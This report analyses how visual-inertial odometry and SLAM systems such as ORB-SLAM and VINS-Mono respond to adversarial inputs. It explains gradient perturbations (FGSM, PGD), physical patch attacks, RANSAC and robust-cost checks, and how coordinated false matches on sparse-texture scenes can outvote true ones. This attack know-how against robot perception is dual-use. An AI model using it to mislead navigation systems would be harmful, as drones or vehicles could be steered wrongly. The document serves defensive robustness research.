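# Geometric versus Learned Visual-Inertial Odometry under Adversarial Inputs

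## How a camera and an inertial sensor track motion, and what an attack on them is

Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) estimates a moving body's path from the images of an on-board camera and the readings of an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines an accelerometer with a gyroscope. Robots, drones, cars and augmented-reality headsets use it, especially where satellite positioning is poor. Visual odometry (VO) is the same task with images alone. David Nistér coined the term "visual odometry" in 2004 and, according to *Tutorial: Visual Odometry*, chose it because the method resembles wheel odometry, in which a vehicle adds up the turns of its wheels.

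Adding up small motions also adds up their small errors, and the accumulated error is called drift. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) reduces drift by keeping a map, which lets the system correct its path when the camera returns to a place it has seen. Campos, Elvira and colleagues (2020) point out in *ORB-SLAM3* that most VO systems discard scene points once they leave the field of view, so they keep drifting even when the camera circles one room.

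Older systems estimate motion with explicit geometry, while many newer ones use a neural network for part or all of the task. A common claim is that geometric systems are harder to fool with deliberately misleading images. Judging that claim requires some understanding of how the systems and the attacks work.

### From two images to a motion

Take a drone that flies at 5 metres per second with a camera recording 30 images a second, the setting of a simulation by Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*. Between two images it moves about 17 cm. ORB-SLAM, a geometric system that Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós (2015), in *ORB-SLAM*, introduced, would recover that motion as follows. (Its third version, ORB-SLAM3, is still one of the most widely adopted SLAM algorithms, according to *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot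 Collaboration* (2026).)

The program looks for keypoints in the newer image. These keypoints are corners, meaning pixels that differ sharply in brightness from a ring of pixels around them. For images between 512 × 384 and 752 × 480 pixels, the program extracts about 1,000 corners at eight scales and uses a grid to spread them over the picture. It gives each corner a 256-bit descriptor that encodes the brightness pattern around it. Two corners match when their descriptors differ in only a few bits.

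Matching starts from a guess. On the assumption that the drone has kept its velocity, the program predicts the new camera pose (position and orientation) and looks for each known point near the spot where that pose would put it. A known point is one whose position in space the program has already triangulated from earlier images. Then it solves for the pose $T$ that keeps the reprojection errors small:

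$$r_j = u_j - \Pi(T, x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the position of point $j$ in space, $\Pi$ is the camera's projection, and $u_j$ is the pixel where the camera saw the point. A correct match leaves an error of around a pixel, while a wrong one usually leaves much more. The optimisation gives these outliers little weight or drops them. When there is no good first guess, as at start-up or after a loss of tracking, RANSAC separates correct matches from outliers by fitting a motion to small random samples of matches and keeping the motion with which most matches agree. Once the program has a first pose, it projects the nearby part of the map into the image, gathers more matches and solves again. In tests by Mur-Artal and colleagues, all this took a median of 31 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor.

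Two slower processes run alongside tracking. The first, bundle adjustment, takes selected images, called keyframes, and adjusts recent camera poses and 3D points together to minimise the total reprojection error. A new point stays in the map only if the tracker finds it in more than a quarter of the images where it should be visible and at least three keyframes observe it. The second process, loop closure, compares each new keyframe with old ones. When it recognises a place, it pulls the two ends of the path together and spreads the correction along the path. Because a false loop closure corrupts the map, the original ORB-SLAM required three consistent candidates in a row and then a geometric fit. In ORB-SLAM3, Campos and colleagues removed most of the wait by verifying the fit against neighbouring keyframes, which are usually already in the map.

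The front end finds and matches features, and the back end computes the motion and the map from the matches. Many systems besides ORB-SLAM are divided this way, though their parts differ. OpenVINS, which won a 2019 drone-racing contest described in Scaramuzza and Zhang's *Benchmarking SLAM*, follows corners from image to image by optical flow, the apparent shift of brightness patterns. It then passes them to a Kalman filter, where ORB-SLAM would use bundle adjustment. An attack on ORB descriptors will not necessarily work against OpenVINS, although both systems are geometric.

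A single camera cannot determine scale. In its images, a 17 cm step in a small courtyard looks the same as a 1.7 m step in a courtyard ten times as large. The inertial sensor's accelerometer provides the missing scale. The sensor also helps when visual tracking fails. When ORB-SLAM3 tracks fewer than 15 map points, it enters a "visually lost" state and uses inertial readings to maintain the estimate for up to five seconds while it searches for matches in a wider window. If that fails, it starts a new map. The inertial sensor also has errors, chiefly biases that change slowly, and the system estimates these partly from the images, so the two sources are not fully independent. Zhang and Lu (2026) explain in *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual–Inertial Estimation?* that an error in one quantity can move into scale, velocity or bias and appear later as drift.

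### Geometric, end-to-end and hybrid systems

A geometric system performs all the steps above with hand-written rules and explicit optimisation. An end-to-end network maps images directly to camera motion. DeepVO uses image sequences alone, and VINet adds inertial readings. In hybrid odometry, a network supplies features, matches or weights, and a geometric solver computes the motion. GCN-SLAM, for example, combines GCNv2, a learned keypoint detector, with the back end of ORB-SLAM2.

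"Classical versus learned" is therefore a range. Zhang and Lu suggest placing a system on it by asking which quantity the network supplies and where it enters the estimator. The network may supply only a better model of the gyroscope's bias. Even ORB-SLAM, at the classical end, depends partly on data, because its place recognition uses a "vocabulary" of typical descriptors that its developers built offline from a large set of images. This mixture affects how to interpret attack results. If a manipulated image breaks GCN-SLAM, that counts against both learned features and the hope that a geometric back end will compensate for a bad front end.

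### What makes an input adversarial

In this report, an adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen to make a system fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes small but "intentionally worst-case perturbations". Robotics researchers use the word more loosely. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) applies it to fog, rain, camera faults and degraded video transmission, and its software searches for the severity at which a SLAM system fails. That is a useful test, but these conditions can occur without an attacker, so this report does not call them adversarial on their own.

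Random noise is also a poor stand-in for an attack. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, and an attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. If the attacker changes each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so the typical shift grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. A 640 × 480 colour image holds 921,600 values, so with equal-sized weights the attacker's pattern moves the sum about 960 times as far as a random one typically does.

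Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. Nemcovsky and colleagues found a corresponding gap in TartanVO, a learned odometry network. Random patterns on a patch in the scene slightly lowered its error, while optimised patterns increased it several times over. A system's ability to cope with noise and drizzle may therefore be very weak evidence of how it behaves under attack.

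Attacks also differ in where the attacker intervenes. An attacker who alters pixels between the camera and the odometry software can compute a new, faint change for every frame, but needs some access to the vehicle's data. An attacker can instead place an adversarial patch in the scene, such as on a wall, without touching the vehicle. The patch doesn't have to be faint, but its fixed pattern has to work at every distance, angle and brightness at which the camera sees it. To address this, Nemcovsky and colleagues computed how a flat patch would appear from each viewpoint and optimised one pattern over the whole flight. Their largest simulated patch measured 30 by 30 metres and covered about 22% of the image on average.

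However, patch attacks are not always tested physically. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studies the recognition step that loop closure depends on. It compares scattered noise with local patches, and its example patches are inserted digitally into the image.

### Gradient attacks and the bound epsilon

The two standard methods for computing a perturbation both use the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to make the model's error grow fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

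$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $J$ is the loss, a number that grows with the error. For a classifier, the error is a wrong label, while for odometry the attacker can use the distance between the estimated and true motion as the loss. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$.

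Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size $\alpha$. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, it reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi_{x+S}$ here means "move back to the nearest permitted image". (It has nothing to do with the camera projection above.) Several small steps can follow a curved error surface that one large step would overshoot.

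In most experiments $S$ requires that no pixel value change by more than $\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows a change of about 13 of the 255 grey levels in an 8-bit image, which a careful viewer may notice as grain. A value of 0.005 allows a change of just over one level, and 0.30 allows about 77, which is plainly visible. The scale has to be stated along with $\epsilon$, because the same number can mean different changes on different scales. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' $\epsilon$ of 0.007 corresponds to one grey level because the network they attacked rescales its inputs. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two levels.

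How much the attacker knows matters as much as $\epsilon$. In a white-box attack, he has the full model and can compute its gradient. In a grey-box attack, he knows part of the model, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters, and in a black-box attack he knows none of the internals. An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target can use a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a model he does have in the hope that it also works on the target. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this to GCN-SLAM in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, using the gradients of an ordinary image classifier. An adaptive attack is designed around the target's particular defences.

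White-box attacks can do much more damage than black-box or transfer attacks. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. FGSM cannot run directly on geometric front ends such as ORB, because ORB's corner test and bit comparisons are threshold decisions with a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Attackers can still use transfer, direct search and hand-designed textures.

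### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is the absolute trajectory error (ATE). *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018) defines it as

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \min_{T}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert T p_i - \hat{p}_i\rVert^2}$$

with estimated positions $p_i$, true positions $\hat{p}_i$ and a rigid transformation $T$ that lays one path over the other as closely as possible. For a single camera without an IMU, evaluators also let $T$ rescale the path. Drift as a percentage of distance travelled is the usual alternative: the position error at the end of a stretch, divided by its length. The winner of the 2019 drone-racing contest drifted by 7%, where Scaramuzza and Zhang put the usual figure on easier recordings at about 1%.

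A small example shows how these numbers can diverge. Suppose the drone flies 10 metres straight ahead in 60 frames, and each frame-to-frame estimate turns the heading a tenth of a degree too far. After two seconds the estimated heading is 6 degrees off and the estimated position is about 53 cm to one side, a drift of 5%. Errors of the same size but random direction would typically put the position only 8 cm off. If the flight continues to 45 metres with the same error per frame, the position is wrong by more than 10 metres, or 23%. An attacker therefore gains far more from small errors that always point the same way than from large random ones, and a patch that stays in view can cause such consistent errors.

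Yet the ATE of the 10-metre flight is only about 4 cm, because the alignment rotates the bent path until it nearly covers the straight one. This rotation is applied only in evaluation, so it doesn't correct the error of a drone steering towards a doorway.

Results tables need a separate column for the share of frames in which tracking is lost. The TUM VI formula counts only tracked poses, so a system that stops tracking early can still have a low error. Gkeka and colleagues instead assign each untracked frame the last pose the system estimated. In one of their indoor recordings, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.05$ made the system lose tracking in 76% of the frames, while the average ATE rose only from 0.21 to 0.30 metres. Whether a lost frame is worse than a wrong pose depends on the vehicle. A drone can detect lost tracking and hover or land, but a smooth false path gives no warning.

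The claim that geometric odometry is more robust is therefore too vague to test. A testable version specifies the attacker, the attacker's access to the vehicle, its software or its surroundings, and the measure of failure.

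## The case that geometric checks protect classical odometry

The case for geometric odometry rests on three testable claims. First, an attacker who can change only what the camera sees must create false matches to affect the estimated path. Second, a series of numerical checks rejects most of those matches. Third, the few that pass carry too little weight to distort the path.

Few authors argue at length that geometric checks protect classical odometry. The clearest statement comes from researchers who set out to defeat the checks. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed printed patterns that mislead the SLAM systems of passing vehicles. They note that existing systems use least-squares optimisation and RANSAC to reduce the errors of individual features, so random adversarial features may not work. Their design relies on this premise, but they offer no measurement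 of it at that point. Gkeka and colleagues similarly describe the ORB-SLAM2 back end as the part that makes GCN-SLAM hard to attack.

Designers of geometric systems mostly take this protection for granted. *VINS-Mono* (Qin, Li and Shen, 2017), which presents a widely used visual-inertial system, leaves one stage of the optimisation without a safeguard on the grounds that the odometry already has "sufficient outlier rejection mechanisms". The paper discusses the difficulties of changing light, blank surfaces and motion blur, but not deliberate attacks.

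There are three reasons to think geometric checks protect classical odometry. A single feature can shift the estimate only a little. All accepted features have to fit the motion of one camera through a rigid scene. The front end uses thresholds and comparisons, so an attacker has no simple gradient to follow.

### From corner to match

FAST, the corner test in ORB-SLAM, compares a pixel $p$ with the 16 pixels on a circle of radius 3 around it. The pixel counts as a corner if an unbroken arc of at least $n$ of those pixels satisfies one of these conditions throughout:

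$$I_x > I_p + t \qquad \text{or} \qquad I_x < I_p - t$$

Here $I$ is brightness and $t$ is a threshold. ORB uses $n = 9$, so with $t = 20$ grey levels, a pixel of brightness 100 needs nine neighbours in a row all above 120 or all below 80. The test keeps out noise on smooth surfaces but does little against printed texture. Chen and colleagues chose black and white dots for their pattern because they pass the test easily.

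Spreading keypoints over the image does more to limit a patch's influence. ORB-SLAM, by Mur-Artal and colleagues, looks for at least five corners in each grid cell and adapts the detection threshold where it finds too few. VINS-Mono keeps 100 to 300 corners and enforces a minimum distance between them. With a minimum of 30 pixels, for example, a 200 by 200 pixel patch has room for roughly 60 corners, however busy its texture.

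If ORB-SLAM spread its 1,000 corners evenly, a patch covering 22% of the image, the largest Nemcovsky and colleagues used, would receive about 220, leaving 780 for the real scene. But when some cells contain no corners, ORB-SLAM changes how many it keeps in the others, so a patch on a blank wall gets a larger share.

ORB's descriptor is a version of BRIEF, which compares the brightness of 256 fixed pairs of points $(x_i, y_i)$ in a smoothed patch around the corner. ORB first rotates the pattern of pairs to the corner's own orientation. Each pair gives one bit, and the distance between two descriptors is the number of bits that differ (the Hamming distance):

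$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } I(x_i) < I(y_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad d(b, b') = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |b_i - b'_i|$$

If the bits were independent coin flips, two unrelated descriptors would differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A limit of 50 bits would be almost ten standard deviations below that average. Descriptor bits from real images are correlated, which makes chance matches more common, but the limit still removes most of them.

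The ratio test deals with corners that resemble each other. It accepts the closest candidate, at distance $d_1$, only if the next closest, at distance $d_2$, is clearly worse:

$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} < \tau$$

$\tau$ is typically between 0.6 and 0.9. On a wall of identical tiles the two distances are nearly equal, so the program discards the match. Campos and colleagues use this test in ORB-SLAM3's place recognition. For ordinary tracking, Mur-Artal and colleagues describe a simpler rule that matches each map point to the best unmatched corner near its predicted position.

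The prediction is itself a strict check. The point must project into the image, and the camera must see it from within 60 degrees of its average viewing direction and from a distance at which ORB can still recognise it. The program then looks only at corners of the expected scale, within a few pixels of the expected place. That place is very accurate in smooth flight. If the drone from the earlier example accelerates at 5 m/s², its motion in the 1/30 of a second between two images differs from the constant-velocity guess by 5.6 mm. For a point 5 metres away and a focal length of 450 pixels, that is half a pixel. Rotation has a larger effect, since an angular acceleration of 10 rad/s² shifts the point by about 5 pixels. A false corner on the other side of the image therefore cannot replace the true one.

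A descriptor bit changes only when the order of two brightness values changes, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient. An attacker who can alter each pixel by at most 13 grey levels ($\epsilon = 0.05$) also cannot flip a pair that differs by more than 26 levels. A faint perturbation therefore leaves most of each descriptor intact in high-contrast parts of the scene. It has more effect on a blank wall, where raising one pixel by 13 levels and lowering its neighbours by 13 creates a contrast of 26, enough to produce a corner at $t = 20$. The bound does not apply to patches, and the missing gradient may only appear to provide safety.

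### RANSAC in numbers

Suppose a share $w$ of all matches is correct and a motion model needs $s$ matches. A random sample contains only correct matches with probability $w^s$, so $N$ samples in a row all contain at least one false match with probability $(1 - w^s)^N$. Setting this equal to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the desired confidence of drawing at least one clean sample, gives

$$N = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^s)}$$

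For $s = 5$ and $p = 0.99$, an inlier share of 0.7 requires about 25 draws, 0.5 requires 145 and 0.3 requires 1,900. The sample size matters as much as the share of false matches:

| Matches per sample | What they determine | $w = 0.7$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alignment of two 3D maps | 11 | 34 | 170 |
| 4 | Homography (motion seen on a flat scene) | 17 | 71 | 570 |
| 5 | Motion between two views of a calibrated camera | 25 | 145 | 1,900 |
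| 8 | Fundamental matrix (motion in a general scene) | 78 | 1,200 | 70,000 |

At start-up, ORB-SLAM runs a fixed number of iterations. Each iteration draws eight matches, using all eight to fit a fundamental matrix and four of them to fit a homography. With 200 iterations, for example, the chance of drawing at least one set of eight correct matches reaches 99% only if at least 62% of all matches are correct.

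Besides finding a clean sample, the check must give the correct motion more votes than any wrong one, and random errors give a wrong motion few votes. A fundamental matrix predicts a line on which each match must lie, and ORB-SLAM accepts matches within about 2 pixels of it. In an image 480 pixels high, the accepted band around a horizontal line covers 0.8% of the height. If 300 matches are correct and 700 are scattered at random, only about 6 of the 700 will support any particular wrong motion, while the correct one gets close to 300 votes. This is the strongest part of the case, but it depends on false matches supporting different motions, and coordinated false matches support the same one.

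### Bundle adjustment and the limit on each match

After matching, the program solves for the motion. Mur-Artal and Tardós (2016), in *ORB-SLAM2*, write the problem for a single image as

$$\{R, t\} = \arg\min_{R,t} \sum_i \rho\left( \lVert x_i - \pi(R X_i + t) \rVert^2_{\Sigma} \right)$$

where $X_i$ is a map point, $x_i$ its observed pixel, and $R$ and $t$ the camera's rotation and translation. The subscript $\Sigma$ means that the error counts in units of its expected size, which is larger for corners found at coarse scales. The projection $\pi$ divides by depth:

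$$\pi(X, Y, Z) = \left( f_x \frac{X}{Z} + c_x,\; f_y \frac{Y}{Z} + c_y \right)$$

with the focal lengths $f_x, f_y$ and the image centre $c_x, c_y$ known from calibration. This version, in which only the camera pose can change, is motion-only bundle adjustment. Local bundle adjustment also moves the points and a group of neighbouring keyframes, while other keyframes that see the same points stay fixed. Full bundle adjustment optimises the whole map apart from its first keyframe, and ORB-SLAM2 runs it after a loop closure.

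In a rigid scene, a point has the same three unknown coordinates in every view, and each observation of it supplies two numbers. If the camera poses are known, two views give four numbers for three unknowns. That leaves one check, which a false match passes if it lies along the predicted line. Three views leave three checks, which is a good reason for ORB-SLAM's rule that a point must be visible in three keyframes to stay in the map. The checks take time, though. In tests by Mur-Artal and colleagues, the mapping thread needed a median of 384 milliseconds per keyframe. At 30 images per second, the tracker could use a false point for about a dozen images before one round of mapping is complete.

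The function $\rho$ limits how hard a single match can pull. ORB-SLAM and VINS-Mono both use the Huber cost. For a squared error $s$ and a limit $\delta$, its standard form is

$$\rho(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s \le \delta^2 \\ 2\delta\sqrt{s} - \delta^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Below the limit $\delta$, the cost is ordinary least squares. Above it, the cost grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so the pull of a match stops growing. The limit is chosen so that only 5% of correct matches exceed it. If a correct match has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one pixel in each direction, its squared error exceeds $s$ with probability $e^{-s/2}$, which equals 5% at $s = 5.99$, an error of 2.45 pixels. The copy of ORB-SLAM2's code published by ROS, the Robot Operating System project, sets $\delta = \sqrt{5.991}$ for single-camera observations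 and $\sqrt{7.815}$ for stereo observations, which consist of three numbers instead of two.

The same value serves as a cut-off in the chi-square test:

$$e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e > 5.99 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{outlier}$$

ORB-SLAM2 runs its pose optimisation four times. After each run, it sets aside matches whose error exceeds the limit, although a match can return if a later pose fits it. Local bundle adjustment removes outliers halfway through and again at the end. These checks also reject about 5% of correct matches, a loss that a system with hundreds of them can tolerate.

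To see the combined effect, suppose a system uses 100 matches to estimate how far the image has shifted sideways. The true shift is zero, 70 matches show this exactly, and 30 false ones all show 50 pixels to the right. Least squares returns the average, 15 pixels. With the Huber cost, the estimate $m$ settles where the pull of the correct matches equals that of the false ones, at $70m = 30 \times 2.45$, so $m$ is 1.05 pixels. The correct matches are now within the 2.45-pixel limit and the false ones are 49 pixels off. The chi-square test removes the false ones, and the next run returns zero.

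The false matches in this example all pointed the same way, but they did not determine the estimate because they were a minority and far from the true value. If 60 of the 100 matches were false, the estimate would shift to their value. A real camera pose has six unknowns and matches scattered over the image, so the share of false matches that would corrupt the estimate need not be exactly half.

### Where the checks sit

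Chen and colleagues name RANSAC among the standard protections, but ORB-SLAM, by Mur-Artal and colleagues, uses it only to start a map, find the camera again after a loss of tracking, and verify a loop. Ordinary tracking relies instead on the predicted pose and on motion-only bundle adjustment with the Huber cost. If the program finds too few matches, it searches a wider area around each point's last position.

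VINS-Mono, by contrast, tracks corners by optical flow, without descriptors, so it cannot apply a descriptor limit or a ratio test at that step. Instead, it removes outliers from each new image by fitting a fundamental matrix with RANSAC before the optimisation.

| Stage | ORB-SLAM3 | VINS-Mono |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | Search near predicted positions, descriptor distance, Huber cost; no RANSAC | Optical flow, RANSAC with a fundamental matrix, Huber cost |
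| Start of a map | RANSAC with two motion models, then a choice between them | More than 30 tracked corners with enough apparent movement, then a five-point solution |
| Tracking lost | Wider search guided by the inertial sensor, relocalisation, then a new map | Return to the start-up procedure |
| Loop closure | Descriptor limit, ratio test, RANSAC on three matches, agreement of three keyframes, gravity check | Consistency check on candidates, RANSAC with a fundamental matrix, RANSAC with known 3D points, Huber cost on the loop |

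RANSAC needs no initial guess, so it can recover the right motion even when the prediction is poor. ORB-SLAM's tracker depends on a good prediction and searches only a small area around each point's predicted position. This makes an attacker's false matches within that area more likely to agree with the prediction. A false match that lands at random within 15 pixels of the predicted position has about a 2.7% chance of falling within 2.45 pixels of it. If the match could land anywhere in a 752 × 480 image, the chance would be about 0.005%.

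Classical systems apply most of their checks at loop closure. In visual-inertial mode, ORB-SLAM3 adds a gravity check. Gravity fixes which way is down, so two views of the same place should agree on pitch and roll once the system has calibrated its inertial sensor. ORB-SLAM3 rejects a proposed loop if it would tilt one part of the map against the other by more than a threshold. VINS-Mono also checks its own output. It reinitialises after a sudden jump in position or rotation, a large change in the estimated sensor biases or a shortage of tracked corners, but a slow, smooth error triggers none of these checks.

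### Evidence on ordinary false matches

The best evidence comes from recordings with moving people, whose clothes and limbs supply corners that don't fit a rigid scene. Mur-Artal and colleagues tested ORB-SLAM on similar camera movements in front of a desk while people either sat or walked. Its error was 0.79 cm with people sitting and 1.24 cm with people walking for one camera movement, and 1.34 cm and 1.74 cm for another. Each figure is the median keyframe error over five runs, after alignment and rescaling.

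Two other geometric systems did worse on the same recordings. PTAM, an earlier system that also matches corners, lost track in both walking sequences. LSD-SLAM, which compares pixel brightness directly, had an error of 12.44 cm in the walking sequence where ORB-SLAM's error was 1.24 cm. Much of ORB-SLAM's result must therefore come from its particular features and checks, not from geometry alone.

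A harder test used a map built while people sat at the desk. ORB-SLAM had to locate the camera in that map from 859 single images recorded while people walked about and blocked the view. It succeeded for 78% of the images, with a typical error of 1.3 cm and a maximum of 5 cm, while PTAM succeeded for none.

Campos and colleagues cite earlier tests of DBoW2, the library that ORB-SLAM and VINS-Mono use to find candidate places. Its raw first guess reaches a precision and a recall of 50 to 80%. Adding checks for geometry and for consistency over time raises precision to 100% and lowers recall to 30 to 40%. With the checks, the system accepted no false matches in those tests but missed well over half of the true ones. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants a false loop, but much less of one for an attacker who only wants to prevent corrections, because the system already misses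 most true matches.

VINS-Mono's results also support this, though the test did less to isolate the causes. Qin and colleagues carried the system along a route of about 700 metres, from a laboratory down a staircase, around a playground and back. Without loop closure, it drifted by 0.88% of the distance. OKVIS, another geometric system, drifted by 2.36% after its tracking became unstable on the stairs.

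None of these experiments measures the error after adding a known proportion of random false matches. By the arithmetic above, a geometric system should cope well even when a large minority of matches are false, and the recordings with walking people are consistent with that. But walking people are a natural disturbance, and the number of false matches they caused is unknown.

Evidence from actual attacks is more mixed. Gkeka and colleagues' perturbations never made GCN-SLAM lose track in a recording of two desks, even at $\epsilon = 0.30$, though the average error grew from 2 to 14 cm. They attribute this to the small camera movements and the many distinct objects. In a second desk recording with faster movement, GCN-SLAM lost track in 96% of frames at the same strength. Because GCN-SLAM's detector is learned, these results test the later checks but not FAST or BRIEF. They suggest that the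 back end protects best where the scene has enough good matches to outnumber the bad ones.

In a roadside test of ORB-SLAM2 by Chen and colleagues, keypoints were mismatched only inside a printed pattern, as defenders of geometric odometry would expect. However, the filtering did not remove these mismatches.

A natural case of the same kind occurred in the ORB-SLAM3 experiments. Campos and colleagues found that corners on clouds can introduce drift in outdoor fisheye recordings because the clouds move slowly. A corner that moves 0.2 pixels per image takes about 12 images to exceed the 2.45-pixel limit, even if the program never adjusts the point's position to follow it. They solved the problem by discarding all points more than 20 metres from the camera in these recordings.

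## The case that geometric checks can be turned against the system

The cloud corners passed ORB-SLAM3's checks because they moved slowly and all in the same direction. An attacker can try to give false matches the same two properties. Geometric checks measure whether matches agree on a motion, and false matches can agree with each other as well as true ones do. Chen and colleagues write that visual odometry has no mechanism to verify whether a feature is authentic. This holds even for ORB-SLAM, whose many checks all test for similarity or agreement.

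### The largest group wins

RANSAC is a quick approximation to consensus maximisation, the search for the motion with which the most matches agree. For a linear model with unknowns $x$ and measurements $(a_i, b_i)$, Chin, Cai and Neumann (2018), in *Robust Fitting in Computer Vision*, write the number of agreeing measurements as

$$\Psi_\epsilon(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(|a_i^\top x - b_i| \le \epsilon\right)$$

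where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error that still counts as agreement. The best $x$ is the one with the highest count, whether or not the measurements behind it are correct.

In the earlier example, 300 correct matches beat 700 false ones only because the false ones were scattered. If 350 of the 700 fit a single false motion, the geometric check would select that motion instead.

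Suppose an attacker has produced 300 matches that agree on a false motion. The table compares a textured room, which also yields 700 true matches, with a nearly bare wall, which yields 150. RANSAC draws 200 samples of eight matches each.

| | Textured room | Bare wall |
|---|---|---|
| True matches | 700 | 150 |
| False matches that agree | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of drawing at least one all-true sample | over 99.9% | 3% |
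| Chance of drawing at least one all-false sample | 1.3% | over 99.9% |
| Motion with the most votes | true | false |

On the bare wall, RANSAC will probably never test the true motion. More draws would not help, because the false motion would get 300 votes and the true one only 150. The false matches then become the inliers, and the later steps discard the true matches as outliers.

Geometric checks can work against the system even without an attacker. *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) gives the example of a large moving object in front of a robot's camera. If most features fall on the object, the robot computes its motion relative to the object.

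ORB-SLAM's ordinary tracking is harder to mislead in this way because it searches for matches only in small areas based on the predicted pose, and a false motion far from that pose produces no matches there. An attacker has to act at start-up or after tracking is lost, or begin with a false motion close to the true one.

### How many true matches are enough

Statisticians distinguish between outliers that arise at random and outliers that an adversary chooses after seeing the correct data. For the second kind, Carlone proves a guarantee for exact consensus maximisation. Of $n$ measurements, at least

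$$\frac{n + \bar{d}}{2}$$

must be correct, where $\bar{d}$ is the smallest number of measurements that determines the answer. If five matches fix a motion, 1,000 matches must include at least 503 true ones.

The correct measurements agree with one another, so the largest agreeing group is at least as big as the correct group. Both groups contain more than half of the measurements, so they must overlap, here by at least $\bar{d}$ measurements. These shared measurements are correct, and there are enough of them to determine the answer. With noisy measurements, the same argument only limits the error.

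The 700 true matches in the textured room meet the condition and the 150 on the bare wall do not. Below the threshold, the answer can still be right if the outliers are random. *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (Antonante, Tzoumas and colleagues, 2020) reports algorithms that withstand 80 to 90% outliers in robot perception tasks such as aligning 3D shapes. These results are of little use for predicting performance under attack. Carlone notes that once adversarial outliers are the majority, they can agree on any answer, and every method that returns a single estimate may be arbitrarily wrong.

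The guarantee also requires that every set of $\bar{d}$ correct measurements determines the answer. Carlone illustrates this with 15 points in space, nine on the true plane and six on a false one. Nine is exactly the number the formula requires, yet consensus maximisation picks the false plane. Four of the nine true points lie on the line where the planes cross, so the false plane fits ten points and the true plane fits only nine.

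In odometry, distant landmarks act like those four points. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 460 pixels has 1,000 matches, 600 of them on buildings 100 metres away. Another 150 lie on real objects 5 metres away, and 250 lie on a patch at the same distance, all consistent with the camera having moved 5 cm further sideways than it did. Those 5 cm shift the buildings by only 0.23 pixels, so the buildings fit both motions. The false motion therefore wins by 850 matches to 750, although three quarters of all matches are correct.

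Finding the largest group is hard. Chin and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of matches and unknowns, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proofs cover linear models, and they think the non-linear models used in vision are unlikely to be easier. Antonante and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation when it knows the number of outliers in advance. *Robust Fitting on a Gate Quantum Computer* (2024) lists the remaining options as exhaustive search and convex relaxation, which replaces the problem with an easier one.

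This worst-case hardness matters little for an attack on odometry, because RANSAC usually does well on ordinary images, and on the bare wall even a perfect solver would return the false motion.

These theorems also assume a stronger adversary than someone with a printed patch. Their adversary can replace any measurement with any value, while a patch affects only the part of the image it covers, and its matches have to come from a picture that stays the same as the camera moves.

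### Where true matches are scarce

A patch's influence depends on how much of the remaining image has texture. If a system spreads its keypoints evenly over every area that contains corners, a patch covering a share $a$ of the image, with textured surroundings covering a share $b$, receives about

$$q = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

of all keypoints. To hold a majority, the patch must be larger than everything else with texture in the image. A one-metre poster seen from 5 metres with the same camera is 92 pixels wide, or 2.8% of a 640 × 480 image. In a fully textured scene it gets about 28 of 1,000 keypoints. It would get half of them only if the other textured areas shrank to 2.8% of the image as well.

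Without spreading, the detector would keep the corners with the highest contrast wherever they were, and a black and white print could take most of the 1,000. Spreading therefore protects a system well in a street or a furnished room, but much less in a plain corridor, over snow, or at night, because few places apart from the print have enough contrast to supply corners. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason their patches raised errors most noticeably in a warehouse, where the system had to rely more on the patch.

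A moderately sized poster will therefore rarely dominate the consensus, but it can still affect the estimate, depending on what is printed on it.

### Distinctive and repetitive prints

A poster with a varied picture, such as a photograph of a crowd, makes a good landmark. Its corners have different descriptors, so the program matches each one to itself. Because the poster doesn't move, these matches support the true motion, and an attacker who covers a bare wall with such posters improves the odometry.

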